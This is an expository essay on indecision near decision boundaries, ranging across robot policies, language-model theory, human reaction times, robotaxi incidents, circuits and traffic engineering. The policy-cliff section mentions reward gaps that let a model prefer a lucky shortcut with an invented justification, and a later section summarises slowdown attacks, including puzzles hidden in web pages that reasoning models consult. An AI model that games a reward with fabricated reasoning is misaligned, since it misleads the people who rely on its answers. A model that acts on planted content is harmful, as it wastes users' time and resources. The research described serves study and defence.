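The same component worked on a real robot with two arms, where either arm could put an apple in a drawer while the other closed it. In 20 trials, the left arm went for the apple 8 times and succeeded in 5, and the right arm went for it 12 times and succeeded in 7. Jia and colleagues note that few robot tasks have such clearly separate options. On a standard set of simulated tasks, their policy learned well without the component.

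### Smooth actions and binned actions

Some policies divide the range of each joint or direction into bins and predict a bin, as a language model predicts a token. This lets the policy jump between separate actions, which can help a car get round an obstacle, but it also adds a boundary at the edge of every bin, including in places where the task has no real alternatives.

*ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares binned and smooth versions of the same robot policy. In simulation, the binned version succeeded in 69.8% of attempts and the smooth one in 62.5%. But the researchers left binned policies out of their tests on real robots because the predictions sometimes spiked and triggered the arm's safety stop. When they replayed recorded demonstrations, an older binned policy's predictions spiked mostly when the robot touched something or an object was partly hidden. At those moments,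 a small change in the camera image made the prediction jump from one bin to another.

This shows that binned policies can be unsafe on real hardware, but it doesn't show how often they would have completed the tasks. The older policy also differed from the smooth one in its training and in how many actions it predicted at a time, so the bins may not explain the whole difference. If the bins are narrow, switching to an adjacent one hardly changes the command, so a large spike suggests that the two most likely bins were far apart and nearly tied.

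Bin edges can also cause trouble in classifiers. Some sensors record only the times at which something changes, and a program must group these events into time bins before classifying them. *On The Robustness-Resolution Tradeoff In Temporal Quantization Of Event Streams* (2026) tests the effect of small errors in the recorded times. With errors of at most a tenth of a bin, classifiers that put each event in a single bin changed 0.25% of their answers on a set of hand gestures, while those that divided each event between neighbouring bins changed none. On another dataset, shifting all the bin edges together made little difference for any of the 64 shifts tested. Shifting the edges only changes which events are hard cases, just as treating nearly equal bales as equal only changes which pairs of bales are hard for the ass to judge.

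The strongest evidence in favour of bins comes from Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* They compared four ways of producing actions, using the same kind of network for all four. Two of them gave continuous values and two gave one of 512 bins for each coordinate. In each pair, one method computed the actions in a single step and the other refined them over several steps. On a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, they succeeded at these rates:

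| Method | Continuous values | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 38.8% | 27.1%, or 49.2% with guidance |
| Several steps | 52.7% | 53.9% |

Guidance strengthens the influence of the robot's observations on the prediction. The binned methods also did well on real robots that threw bottles into bins, opened pen caps and turned mugs upright.

Yi and colleagues conclude that the bins are fine enough for precise work. The weakness of the single-step binned method is that it predicts a whole sequence of movements but picks the bin for each moment and each direction separately. If passing on the left and passing on the right are about equally likely, it may pick a leftward movement for one moment and a rightward one for the next. As with Taylor's two players, each choice is sensible by itself, but the choices don't match. Refining the sequence in several steps helps because later choices can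 depend on earlier ones. Guidance helps by making a near tie less likely.

The single-step continuous method had the opposite fault of smoothing the movements too much, so they changed less abruptly than those in the demonstrations. The methods had similar average errors in predicting the demonstrated actions, and lower error didn't consistently go with greater success.

These results are compatible with smooth policies performing well elsewhere. Jia and colleagues' policy had the highest success rate on all 14 of their real-robot tasks, and mostly moved more smoothly than the human demonstrators. But they compared it only with other policies that output continuous values, so its success isn't evidence against dividing actions into bins.

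In their simulated tasks the gripper could only be open or closed, so they made that discrete decision with a separate small classifier. When they instead represented the gripper's state as a continuous quantity and used its sign to open or close it, success early in training was 74.5%, compared with 79.2% with the classifier. Later in training the gap almost disappeared.

Smooth outputs suit smooth movements, but a policy facing distinct alternatives must choose one and keep to it throughout the sequence of actions. Dividing the outputs into bins can provide such a choice, but only if the program makes the separate predictions agree.

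### Language models and small changes to a prompt

A language model's input is discrete, so no prompt lies between two neighbouring ones, but a kind of continuity still holds for long prompts. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two prompts of equal length by the fraction of tokens that differ. They prove that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that changing at most a fraction δ of the tokens changes each next-token probability by at most ε.

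The same δ works for prompts of every length. If δ is 1%, changing ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000, or a hundred in a prompt of 10,000, can't move the probabilities by more than ε. Changing a single word in a long enough prompt therefore has little effect, even if the word is important, unless it is the last token.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The two prompts end in the same token.
- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.
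- The functions inside the model are continuous.
- The numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed bounds. The common sinusoidal and rotary encodings meet this condition, but some others don't.

The theorem holds because attention is a weighted average. Changing one token in a thousand changes an average over all of them by roughly a thousandth. Early tokens complicate the proof because the second token averages over only two tokens and the third over only three, so changing the first token strongly affects the next few. Pasten and colleagues show that this effect stays limited through all the layers.

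A second theorem, called isolation, follows from the first. Here, a model eventually learns an infinite sequence if, from some point on, it always gives the correct next symbol the highest probability, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose a model eventually learns the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on. A second sequence is the same except for a 1 in every thousandth place. If one in a thousand is below the model's threshold, the model will confidently predict 0 even where a 1 is due. No such model can therefore learn all repeating sequences, though one can learn any finite set of them.

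The "dilemma" in the paper's title is that some sequences must remain unlearned. A model can avoid this only by accepting "doubts", letting the margin between the top probabilities shrink towards zero. This corresponds to Buridan's ass choosing each option with probability near one half.

The researchers tested the first theorem with a prompt of 190 zeros and an instruction to continue the sequence with 0s and 1s. They made 100 altered versions for each number of changed zeros. When they changed a single zero, none of the models they tested changed its next symbol in any version. With nine zeros changed, nearly all the models never changed it. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect, and early changes had almost none. These results fit the theorem but aren't evidence of a mistake, since 0 is a reasonable guess after a long run of mostly zeros.

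In a more practical test, the correct answer did depend on one token. The researchers took 100 short Python functions and broke each by changing a token, for example by replacing "=" with "for". They asked the models whether the code was free of syntax errors, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models usually didn't respond to the error. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters responded in 21% of cases, while Microsoft's phi-4 gave the same output every time. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models were more sensitive. These were fairly small models that had to answer in one token, so the test is weak evidence of what larger models can do if they reason first.

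The theorem and the tests show insensitivity to small changes in the prompt, not delay in answering. A transformer does the same fixed sequence of calculations for a close case as for a clear one, so a model that answers in one token takes no longer near a decision boundary, though its answer there may be wrong or uncertain.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Pasten and colleagues say that a fixed number of reasoning steps works like extra layers, so the theorem still applies, but that it may fail if the number of steps grows with the prompt. These models can also answer late, because after each token they either continue reasoning or give an answer. When two answers are nearly tied, a model might write for longer or reverse itself.

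The theorem does not predict how long a decision would take. A test would count the tokens and reversals on a series of problems whose two best answers get steadily closer in merit. If decision time followed the logarithmic law, each halving of the difference in merit would add about the same number of tokens.

### When a tiny change flips the choice

A policy that always takes the best option is too sensitive, since a very small change can reverse what it does. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this for changes in the reward used to train a policy, while the state stays the same.

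Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. If no reward changes by more than r, no value of Q changes by more than r/(1 − γ), so Q depends continuously on the reward. The best action also depends continuously on the reward, as long as it is unique for all rewards close to the original.

When two actions are tied for best, a policy that picks one of them can jump when the reward changes slightly. Xu constructs arbitrarily small changes in reward that make the other action the only best one, so the policy must switch to it. Randomising doesn't remove the jump, because a policy that chooses evenly between the tied actions would move from 50% for each to 100% for one under the same change.

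For language models, this matters most when the reward leaves something out. Suppose training rewards only a correct final answer. An honest derivation then earns the same reward as a lucky shortcut with an invented justification, and an accidental feature of the reward may determine which one the model prefers. Designers can also use the effect deliberately, for instance by adding a small length penalty to make a model prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

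Xu proposes that this explains several known failures, including deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions. The mathematics shows that optimal policies can behave this way. The explanation is weaker for particular models, because real training only approximates an optimal policy and changes the model in small steps.

One remedy is to reward the policy for randomness, a technique called entropy regularization. If the first of two actions has a value d higher than the second, the policy takes the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the weight on randomness in the reward. If T is 0.1, changing d from −0.001 to 0.001 raises this probability only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. The policy is continuous, but near a tie it takes each action about half the time.

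Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, shows where small changes in the values of actions can change which action is best. He defines the action gap in a state as the value of the best action minus that of the second best. If the values vary continuously with the state, the gap is zero at every decision boundary. He proves that if every value shifts by at most ε, the best action can change only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. This is because the best action can lose at most ε and a rival can gain at most ε, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2ε. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, for example, errors of up to 0.4 can't reverse the choice, but errors of 0.6 might.

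Together, the two results bound the effect of changing the rewards. If γ is 0.99 and no reward changes by more than 0.001, no value changes by more than 0.1, so the best action stays the same wherever its value exceeds every other action's by more than 0.2.

When the choice does flip, the new action is at most 2ε worse than the old one by the original values, so the flip loses little value, just as either bale will do for the ass. This bound doesn't cover anything the reward doesn't include, such as whether the model's explanation is honest. It also applies only to switching between the two options, not to averaging them. In front of an obstacle, turning left and turning right may be worth almost the same, while driving straight ahead, the average of the two, is far worse than either.

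## What hesitation costs and who can exploit it

Near a decision boundary, an agent's options are worth almost the same, so it loses little by taking the worse one. Lamport describes a cautious driver at a railway crossing, who hesitates only when he has time to cross safely but not so much time that waiting would be silly.

Hesitating can do far more harm than choosing the worse option. Suppose crossing before the train would save the driver one minute, and a collision would shorten his life by 38 years, or about 20 million minutes. If he is still undecided after five seconds, he will be on the track. Suppose also that he moves away from indecision as the ass does, with a time constant of half a second, and that his initial leaning is equally likely to be anywhere between crossing and waiting. He then runs out of time with probability e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. His expected loss from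 indecision is about 900 minutes, compared with a loss of one minute from choosing the wrong option.

The danger of hesitating also depends on how fast the harm arrives. An ass takes days to starve, as Lamport points out, while a few seconds of hesitation at a railroad crossing can kill. Lamport suspects that people also drive into telephone poles because they can't decide in time which side to pass on. There is little evidence for or against this. When a driver dies at a crossing and nobody can explain it, people naturally assume that he didn't see the train or misjudged its speed.

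### How long people spend on near ties

Lamport complained that psychologists draw finite reaction-time curves even where their models predict an infinite time at a tie. He found one paper in which the measured times fitted the author's formula perfectly, but the author still drew a finite curve and never mentioned that the formula predicts an infinite time at a tie.

Lamport's complaint about that author is fair, because the author's curve contradicted his own formula. But a finite curve can be correct if it shows average times. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of such choices, a person keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option, moving faster when the options differ more in value, and jitters at random. The person chooses left when the total reaches some level b and right when it reaches −b.

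At an exact tie there is no drift, but the jitter eventually carries the total to one level or the other. If b is 1 and jitter alone would typically move the total by about 1 in a second, the average decision time at a tie is one second. About one tied choice in 180,000 takes more than ten seconds, and any time limit will sometimes be exceeded. The noisy ass behaved the same way. So psychologists can plot a finite average at the tie even though decision times there have no maximum.

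In the simplest version of the model, b never changes, which suits a person who knows how much better the better option is but not which one it is. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) consider a person who doesn't know the size of the difference and loses a constant amount of utility for every second she spends gathering evidence. If she has been looking for a long time and her total is still near zero, the options are probably almost equal, so she has little to gain by continuing. She should therefore settle for weaker evidence as time goes on, and in the long run the best value of b shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

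Her late choices are then less accurate. For a given pair of options, the odds that she picks the better one are e^(kb) to 1, where k depends on the difference in value and the amount of noise. Suppose kb is 2 at the start, so she is right 88% of the time. Once b has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, she is right only 55% of the time. In the model, then, her late choices are nearly random, but she loses little by this when the options really are close in value.

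Experiments often find that slower choices are less accurate, even though a slower person has seen more evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that people stop early when the evidence is clear, as it tends to be for easy problems, so the slow choices are mostly the hard ones. In their comparison, an approximation to the optimal falling boundary described more subjects than a constant boundary or an exponentially falling one did. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in players' moves in a board game.

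However, people don't seem to give up on near ties early enough. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, gave people choices in which the difficult decisions had the least at stake, so the best use of time was to hurry through those and think about the others. Instead, people spent too long on options nearly equal in value, even when they had an incentive not to. They used their time better once the researchers began to cut off decisions that took too long.

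In an experiment by Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), people whose time was worth more spent less of it on each decision and made more errors, as a rational person would. But they acknowledge that earlier studies, in which people took longer to choose between lotteries of nearly equal value, appear to conflict with their model. Both findings can be true, because people may take into account how much their time is worth and still spend too much of it on near ties.

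A cut-off helps in these experiments because a wrong choice does little harm and a forced choice is still definite. It would not help in the same way if it forced a driver to choose when he was already halfway onto the track, where a wrong choice could kill him.

### One push, or constant correction

An agent rarely ends up close to a decision boundary by chance, but an adversary can put it there on purpose, just as one could set the payoff at the threshold of Taylor's players. How much delay the adversary can cause depends on whether he acts once or repeatedly.

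Suppose he can place the ass once, within a distance ε of the midpoint, where ε is measured as a fraction of the distance from the midpoint to a bale. By the logarithmic law, he can count on a delay of about τ × ln(1/ε). Aiming a thousand times more accurately adds only about 7τ. Even if he could place the ass with τ = 1 second to within the width of an atom, it would reach a bale after about 22 seconds. Random jolts limit him further. If they move the ass by about a micrometre, aiming more finely than that doesn't help, and he gains roughly 14 seconds.

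Suppose an attacker can time every change of a circuit's input to within 0.1 picoseconds of the worst moment. Each change is then about 5,000 times as likely to cause a failure as one that arrives at random. Of Ginosar's two example chips, the hot one with two flip-flops would fail every 22 milliseconds instead of about every two minutes. The ordinary one would go from one failure in 4 × 10^29 years to one in about 10^26 years, which is still negligible. Allowing plenty of settling time to prevent chance failures therefore also protects a circuit against a single well-timed input change.

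An adversary who can watch the ass and correct its position needs much less skill. Suppose he sees its position once a second, to within a millimetre, and each time pushes it as close to the midpoint as he can. Each push leaves the ass at most a millimetre off centre, and it drifts to at most 2.7 millimetres before the next push, so he can keep it undecided for as long as he likes. With only one push of the same accuracy, he could count on about six seconds of indecision. With repeated pushes, he could even look just once every six seconds, though he would then have to move the ass back by up to 40 centimetres each time.

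This difference probably explains the test circuit that Lamport mentions, which can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. Even if the arbiter's time constant were a microsecond, delaying it by a millisecond with one input would require timing that input to about one part in e^1000, a number with 435 digits. No circuit is that precise. If the exponential law holds for this arbiter, the test circuit must have kept adjusting its input while the arbiter was undecided. This is an inference, since Lamport doesn't describe how the circuit worked.

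An attacker's corrections work only while the agent responds to its input. A latch disconnects its input at the clock tick, so the attacker can push it only once. A person watching traffic, or a car that reads its cameras many times a second, keeps responding until the action is complete.

### Inputs that slow down neural networks

Researchers have built inputs that slow neural networks down, in at least one case by keeping the network close to a tie between answers. Some image classifiers save time with early exits, which are small classifiers placed partway through the network. The network stops at the first exit that gives a confident enough answer. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, altered images slightly to spread the answer at every exit as evenly as they could over the possible categories. People could not see the changes, but the network had to run through almost all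 its layers.

The attack removed 90–100% of the benefit of the early exits. In a common arrangement, where a small device runs the first layers and a remote server runs the rest, answers took 1.5 to 5 times as long. The attack needed a separate alteration for each image to do this. A single alteration applied to all images removed only 5–45% of the benefit.

Of the slowdown attacks described here, this one is most like deliberately starving Buridan's ass. But the delay is limited, because the network answers at its last layer whether or not it is confident. The remaining danger is a wrong answer, which the attack usually made more likely.

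Other attacks slow a system by giving it more work. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts an earlier test on a commercial translation service, in which a single input designed to require heavy computation raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attackers hid unrelated puzzles in web pages and other material that the models consult. On one set of questions, the models produced 46 times as much reasoning and still answered the user correctly. The delay came from the harder question the attackers had added and not from indecision, since the user's own question was no closer to a tie than before.

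In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested models that look at a road scene and decide what a vehicle should do. Adding readable text to the scene made the models take up to 6.96 times as long to decide. When the researchers printed the text and put it in front of a camera, the models took up to 4.74 times as long. Such a delay could matter a great deal in a moving vehicle.

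The paper's worked example suggests that the model's output grew longer mainly because the text gave it extra work, rather than because the moral dilemmas in some of the text put it near a tie. A sentence containing a dilemma made the output 4.35 times as long, a plain physics calculation made it 4.25 times as long, and a programming task lengthened it more than either.

All these attackers were researchers testing what was possible. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of such attacks, but its real-world example of the danger is the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when ordinary users overloaded the service. So there is good evidence that people could exploit slow reasoning, but much less evidence that anyone outside a laboratory has done so. The survey also reports that researchers understand little about why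 models overthink.

### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball treats crossing a road as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers because a distracted or drunk driver might not stop. If automated cars always stop, pedestrians can cross whenever they like, and the cars will move slowly through busy streets.

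A pedestrian benefits from a car that always yields because its rule is firm and she knows it, not because the car is indecisive. Protesters in San Francisco also deliberately exploited the caution of driverless cars in 2023, immobilising them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Those cars were nowhere near a tie between driving and stopping.

A pedestrian who wanted to exploit hesitation itself would have to act like the adversary who keeps correcting. She could stand at the kerb, lean forward whenever the car began to move, and lean back whenever it stopped to wait. This should work on any car that keeps revising its estimate of whether she will step out, and she would only need to see the car, not understand its software. Documented cases of people doing this on purpose are hard to find, and a car that waits for a hesitant pedestrian looks the same whether or not she means to delay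 it.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms, held back its response. The Board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone.

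The changing labels suggest that Herzberg and her bicycle were close to the boundaries between the software's categories. That need not have been dangerous, because the software produced every label promptly and the car should have slowed down for a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object crossing in front of it. The harm came about because the software restarted its forecast whenever the label changed. If it had kept its record of her path, it could have changed labels just as often and still predicted the collision.

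Two other faults were unrelated to ties. The designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software never gave her the correct label. The one-second delay was also the same for every hazard, however clear. Near ties therefore contributed to this crash only because the design made each change of label harmful.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped before junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of them, so other drivers had to swerve around the taxis.

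Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Occasionally, though, a car sends a request for confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer while traffic built up around them.

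Some of the cars may have requested help because they were close to a boundary, since a car presumably asks when it isn't confident enough to go. But the long waits came from the queue. Asking for help is a sensible default if close cases are rare and unrelated. In a power cut, many occur at once, and a default that would delay one car by a few seconds can block traffic across a city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

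Several stoppages in 2026 had other causes. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes a video of 23 cars lined up behind a parked truck. He attributes the queue to a double solid line that the cars would not cross, in which case they were following a rule. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports on cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out. In November, several cars stalled on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A car may stop in a flood because it has no good option rather than because it can't decide between two.

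*'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes and finally called the police. The delay remains unexplained, but it is very unlikely to be the kind of indecision that starved Buridan's ass. If a car's time constant were even ten seconds, the chance of its indecision lasting 50 minutes would be e^(−300). A fault, a lost connection or an unanswered request is far more plausible.

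The incident that looks most like hesitation took place on a motorway on 6 November 2026, while police cars were holding back traffic so that a crew could clear debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which a driverless taxi edges towards a gap beside the police cars, hesitates, and falls back into line after officers close the gap. The video can't show whether the car was near a boundary between passing and waiting or was following a clear rule to pass until the gap disappeared.

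California's regulators were more worried about cars that kept going. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred the company from its freeways on 11 November after this incident and another in which three cars drove into a closed construction zone. Waymo then issued a recall that also covered junctions where officers direct traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. After the power cut, the company had promised updates to make its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". These reports don't connect those updates with the freeway incidents, but the two sets of failures show that a fleet can be too hesitant in one place and too bold in another.

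### Flipping a decisive agent

Making an agent more decisive near a boundary exposes it to a different attack, in which an adversary changes its choice instead of delaying it. To delay the one-second ass by 20 seconds with a single push, an adversary has to leave the animal within a nanometre of the midpoint. To send it to the other bale, he only has to push it any distance past the midpoint.

Hong and colleagues measured both effects on the same networks. They first tried existing attacks, which alter an image to produce a wrong answer. On one network, such an attack reduced accuracy from 87% to 3%, and the network stopped earlier than before. The altered images had moved well past the boundary, so the early exits gave wrong answers with high confidence. To cause delay, they had to design a new attack that kept the images near the tie.

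A flip near a tie does little harm if the two options really are nearly equal, but they may not be if the agent's values are wrong. For example, a network may label a picture of a dog as a truck after an invisible change. A human observer would easily recognize the dog, and the picture was close to a boundary only because the network had put the boundary in the wrong place.

An adversary who can repeatedly change an agent's decision can also delay it. For example, a perfectly decisive ass might always walk towards the heavier of two hay bales and be able to detect any difference in weight. The adversary waits until the ass has almost arrived, then moves a few grams of hay from that bale to the other, and the ass turns round at once. If the adversary does this every time, the ass will starve without ever having hesitated. Sharper judgement doesn't help, because the weights really do change.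 The ass would be safe if it stopped comparing the bales once it had set off.

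## How engineers make indecision rare or harmless

Engineers use several remedies for indecision, such as keeping to a choice once made. These can be sorted by which of the proof's five premises they give up, if any. A designer who wants no failures has to give up at least one. Nobody knows how to give up continuity in a physical device, so the remaining options are the fixed deadline, the separate outcomes, the connected inputs and the dependence on the input. A designer can also keep all five premises and make failure so rare that something else will break first.

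### Taking more time

Engineers can make failure rare by starting the decision earlier. In Lamport's example, a computer has to decide whether to interrupt its program for an outside signal. It can start deciding now and act on the answer three instructions later, instead of having to decide before the next instruction. The extra flip-flops in a synchronizer also give the decision more time.

A deadline still exists, but the chance of missing it falls exponentially as the time allowed increases. For example, doubling the driver's five seconds at the railway crossing would reduce his chance of running out of time from one in 22,000 to about one in 485 million.

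The extra time helps only if the driver uses it to finish one decision. If he looks at the train every second and reconsiders, each look can put him back near the boundary. A latch avoids this by disconnecting its input at the clock tick. But an early decision relies on older information, so a driver who commits ten seconds ahead can't allow for a train that speeds up in the last five.

Where waiting is safe, it is better to give up the deadline. The driver who stops in front of the tree does this, and so does an arbiter that withholds both grants until it has settled. Both first reach a state in which waiting does no harm, and then decide. They may still occasionally wait a long time.

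Lamport mentions a practical reason why most computers don't work this way. If each instruction had to wait for a pulse signaling that the decision was complete, a faulty part that lost a single pulse would hang the machine. From outside, a lost pulse looks the same as a slow decision. A timer could restart the machine after a while, but decisions would then have a deadline again.

### Accepting something in between

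If a blend of the options is acceptable, the decision no longer has to be discrete. A heater that can only be on or off has to switch at some temperature, but one with adjustable power can run at 40%, so a small change in temperature makes only a small change in heat. This works well if the blend is about as good as the options, but it doesn't help a driver heading for a tree, because averaging left and right means driving straight into it.

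In a less obvious version of this remedy, a circuit computes with an undecided bit instead of waiting for a synchronizer to settle it. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen, 2016) describes how to design such circuits so that the uncertainty can't spread.

Their basic example is a selector, a circuit with two data inputs, a and b, and a control input, s. It should output a if s is 0 and b if s is 1. The usual design computes

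(NOT s AND a) OR (s AND b)

If a and b are both 1, the output should be 1 whatever s is. But if s is at an in-between voltage, the first half of the circuit may read it as 1 and the second half as 0. Both halves then output 0, and so does the whole circuit. An undecided bit is therefore worse than an unknown one, which both halves would read as the same value.

The cure is to add a third term:

(NOT s AND a) OR (s AND b) OR (a AND b)

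The new term is 1 whenever a and b are both 1. An OR gate with a steady 1 on one input outputs 1 even if its other inputs are undecided, so the output is correct in this case. When a and b differ, the output can still be undecided, and by Marino's impossibility theorem no added gate can prevent this.

Friedrichs and colleagues apply this to keeping several clocks in step. Each part of the system measures how far its own clock pulses are from the others', and a measurement may fall between two whole numbers of ticks, x and x + 1. If the measurement is recorded in a Gray code, only one bit is then undecided, and either value of that bit gives x or x + 1. The circuit computes a correction from these measurements without adding to the uncertainty, then converts it into a voltage that adjusts the clock's speed. An undecided bit therefore changes the speed only slightly, by no more than the measurement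 error would. The system never has to decide between x and x + 1, because any speed in between is fine.

How far indecision spreads through a circuit depends as much on how the circuit encodes numbers as on its gates. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* gives the example of adding 37 to a number that is either 26 or 27. The sum is 63 or 64, which in ordinary binary is 00111111 or 01000000. These differ in seven of their eight bits, so one undecided bit in the input makes seven undecided bits in the output. Those seven bits could settle to any number from 0 to 127. With a code that combines a Gray code with a few extra bits, an adder given "25 or 26" and 37 produced "62 or 63", and one given "47, 48 or 49" and 21 produced "68, 69 or 70".

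The more uncertainty the code has to tolerate, the more extra bits it needs. For some functions, a circuit that keeps the uncertainty from spreading must also be exponentially larger than an ordinary one, though latches that hide an undecided state until it settles can reduce the overhead to linear.

Friedrichs and colleagues contrast their method with speculative computing, in which the circuit computes one result for 0 and another for 1 while a synchronizer works on the undecided bit, then picks the one it needs. This hides the delay the synchronizer adds, but ten undecided bits would require 1,024 results, and the synchronizer can still fail.

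### Keeping inputs away from the boundary

Inside a computer, the clock prevents hard cases by ensuring that no signal changes while another circuit is reading it. Beer and Ginosar point out that designers can sometimes do the same for two clocks from a common source, unless small variations in the clocks let a signal change during a reading. Nobody can do this for a keystroke, because it would require controlling both when the key is pressed and when the computer reads it.

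Traffic engineers apply the same remedy to drivers. When a light turns yellow, drivers far from the junction stop and drivers very close to it carry on. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) calls the stretch of road in between, where some stop and others go, the decision zone. Based on earlier studies, it places the zone between about 5.5 and 2.5 seconds of travel from the stop line, or 365 to 165 feet at 45 miles an hour.

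The manual distinguishes the decision zone from a dilemma zone, in which a driver can neither stop safely nor reach the junction before the yellow ends. A longer yellow light removes the dilemma zone but not the decision zone, which arises from drivers' judgement and reactions.

The starting positions from which Buridan's ass starves are rare, but cars are often in the decision zone. On a road that carries 600 cars an hour, a light that turned yellow at random moments would catch an average of one car in the zone for every two yellows. Like Taylor's two players, two drivers may need to make the same choice, and they can crash even if each decides promptly. If the first driver stops and the second has decided to go, the second car runs into the first.

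To keep cars out of the zone, engineers put a detector in the road where the zone begins. Each car that crosses it keeps the light green until the car has had time to leave the zone, about three seconds. The light turns yellow when a long enough gap appears in the traffic.

The signal controller now has its own close case, when a car reaches the detector just as the green is ending. The design works because a mistake at this new boundary does almost no harm. The car is still 5.5 seconds from the stop line, so the driver can easily stop.

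The protection fails when traffic is too heavy. Drivers on the other road can't wait forever, so the green has a maximum length, and at that point the light changes wherever the cars are. The protection also fails when the controller has to end the green to stay synchronized with other junctions.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Field Evaluation of Detection-Control System* (2015) tested a more elaborate version at eight junctions in four US states. The system is designed to turn the light yellow when there are no trucks and at most one car in the zone. In 28 one-hour periods, it reduced the number of vehicles caught in the zone by 73% and the number running the red light by 82%. The green also reached its maximum length 51% less often.

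These figures probably overstate the system's advantage over older ones, since all three Florida junctions and the one in Louisiana had no such protection before. The evidence on crashes is weaker. An earlier study of five junctions in Texas found 39% fewer severe crashes on the roads the system controlled. The newer analysis found 9% fewer crashes of the relevant types, with a standard deviation of 15%, so the true effect could easily be zero. The system clearly keeps cars out of the zone, but nobody has shown how many crashes this prevents.

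Traffic engineers can also make the wrong choice less harmful. Some signals use a car's speed to predict whether it will run the red light, and if so, they keep all directions red a little longer.

### Settling a tie by rank

A fixed priority rule is more useful than always ordering vanilla, because it ignores the input only when there is a tie to break.

Airliners use such a rule to avoid collisions. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), TCAS II advises pilots to make vertical manoeuvres when another aircraft is a threat. If both aircraft have the system, their advisories must be complementary. Either aircraft can climb while the other descends, but if both climb, they may collide.

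Each aircraft's computer predicts the other's path and works out whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance between them. Once it has chosen, it sends the other aircraft a message that limits it to the opposite direction. Usually one computer identifies the threat slightly earlier, so its message settles the matter. Occasionally both choose at the same moment, and they may choose the same direction. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher address then reverses its choice. (A transponder is a radio that replies to signals from radar and other aircraft, and its address is a fixed number that identifies the aircraft.)

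The rule works because the addresses are stored whole numbers that don't depend on where the aircraft are, so comparing them is easy however evenly matched the two manoeuvres may be. The timing can still be close, because a message may arrive at almost the same moment as the other computer makes its choice. If that computer uses the message, it chooses the opposite direction. If it doesn't, the address rule corrects any clash, so the aircraft still end up with opposite advisories.

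A fixed rank can give control to the wrong aircraft, though. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined a proposal to improve how TCAS reverses an advisory during an encounter. The change could help in only half the cases of one known fault, because the aircraft with the lower address controls the choice of direction. The rule also doesn't help if a pilot does the opposite of what the system advises. The FAA warns that collision avoidance systems alone don't ensure safe separation in every case.

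### Waiting for a random time

Two identical machines may have no rank to break a tie. Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to one shared cable. If two started sending at the same time, they garbled each other's messages and had to try again. If both had waited the same fixed time before each retry, they would have kept colliding forever.

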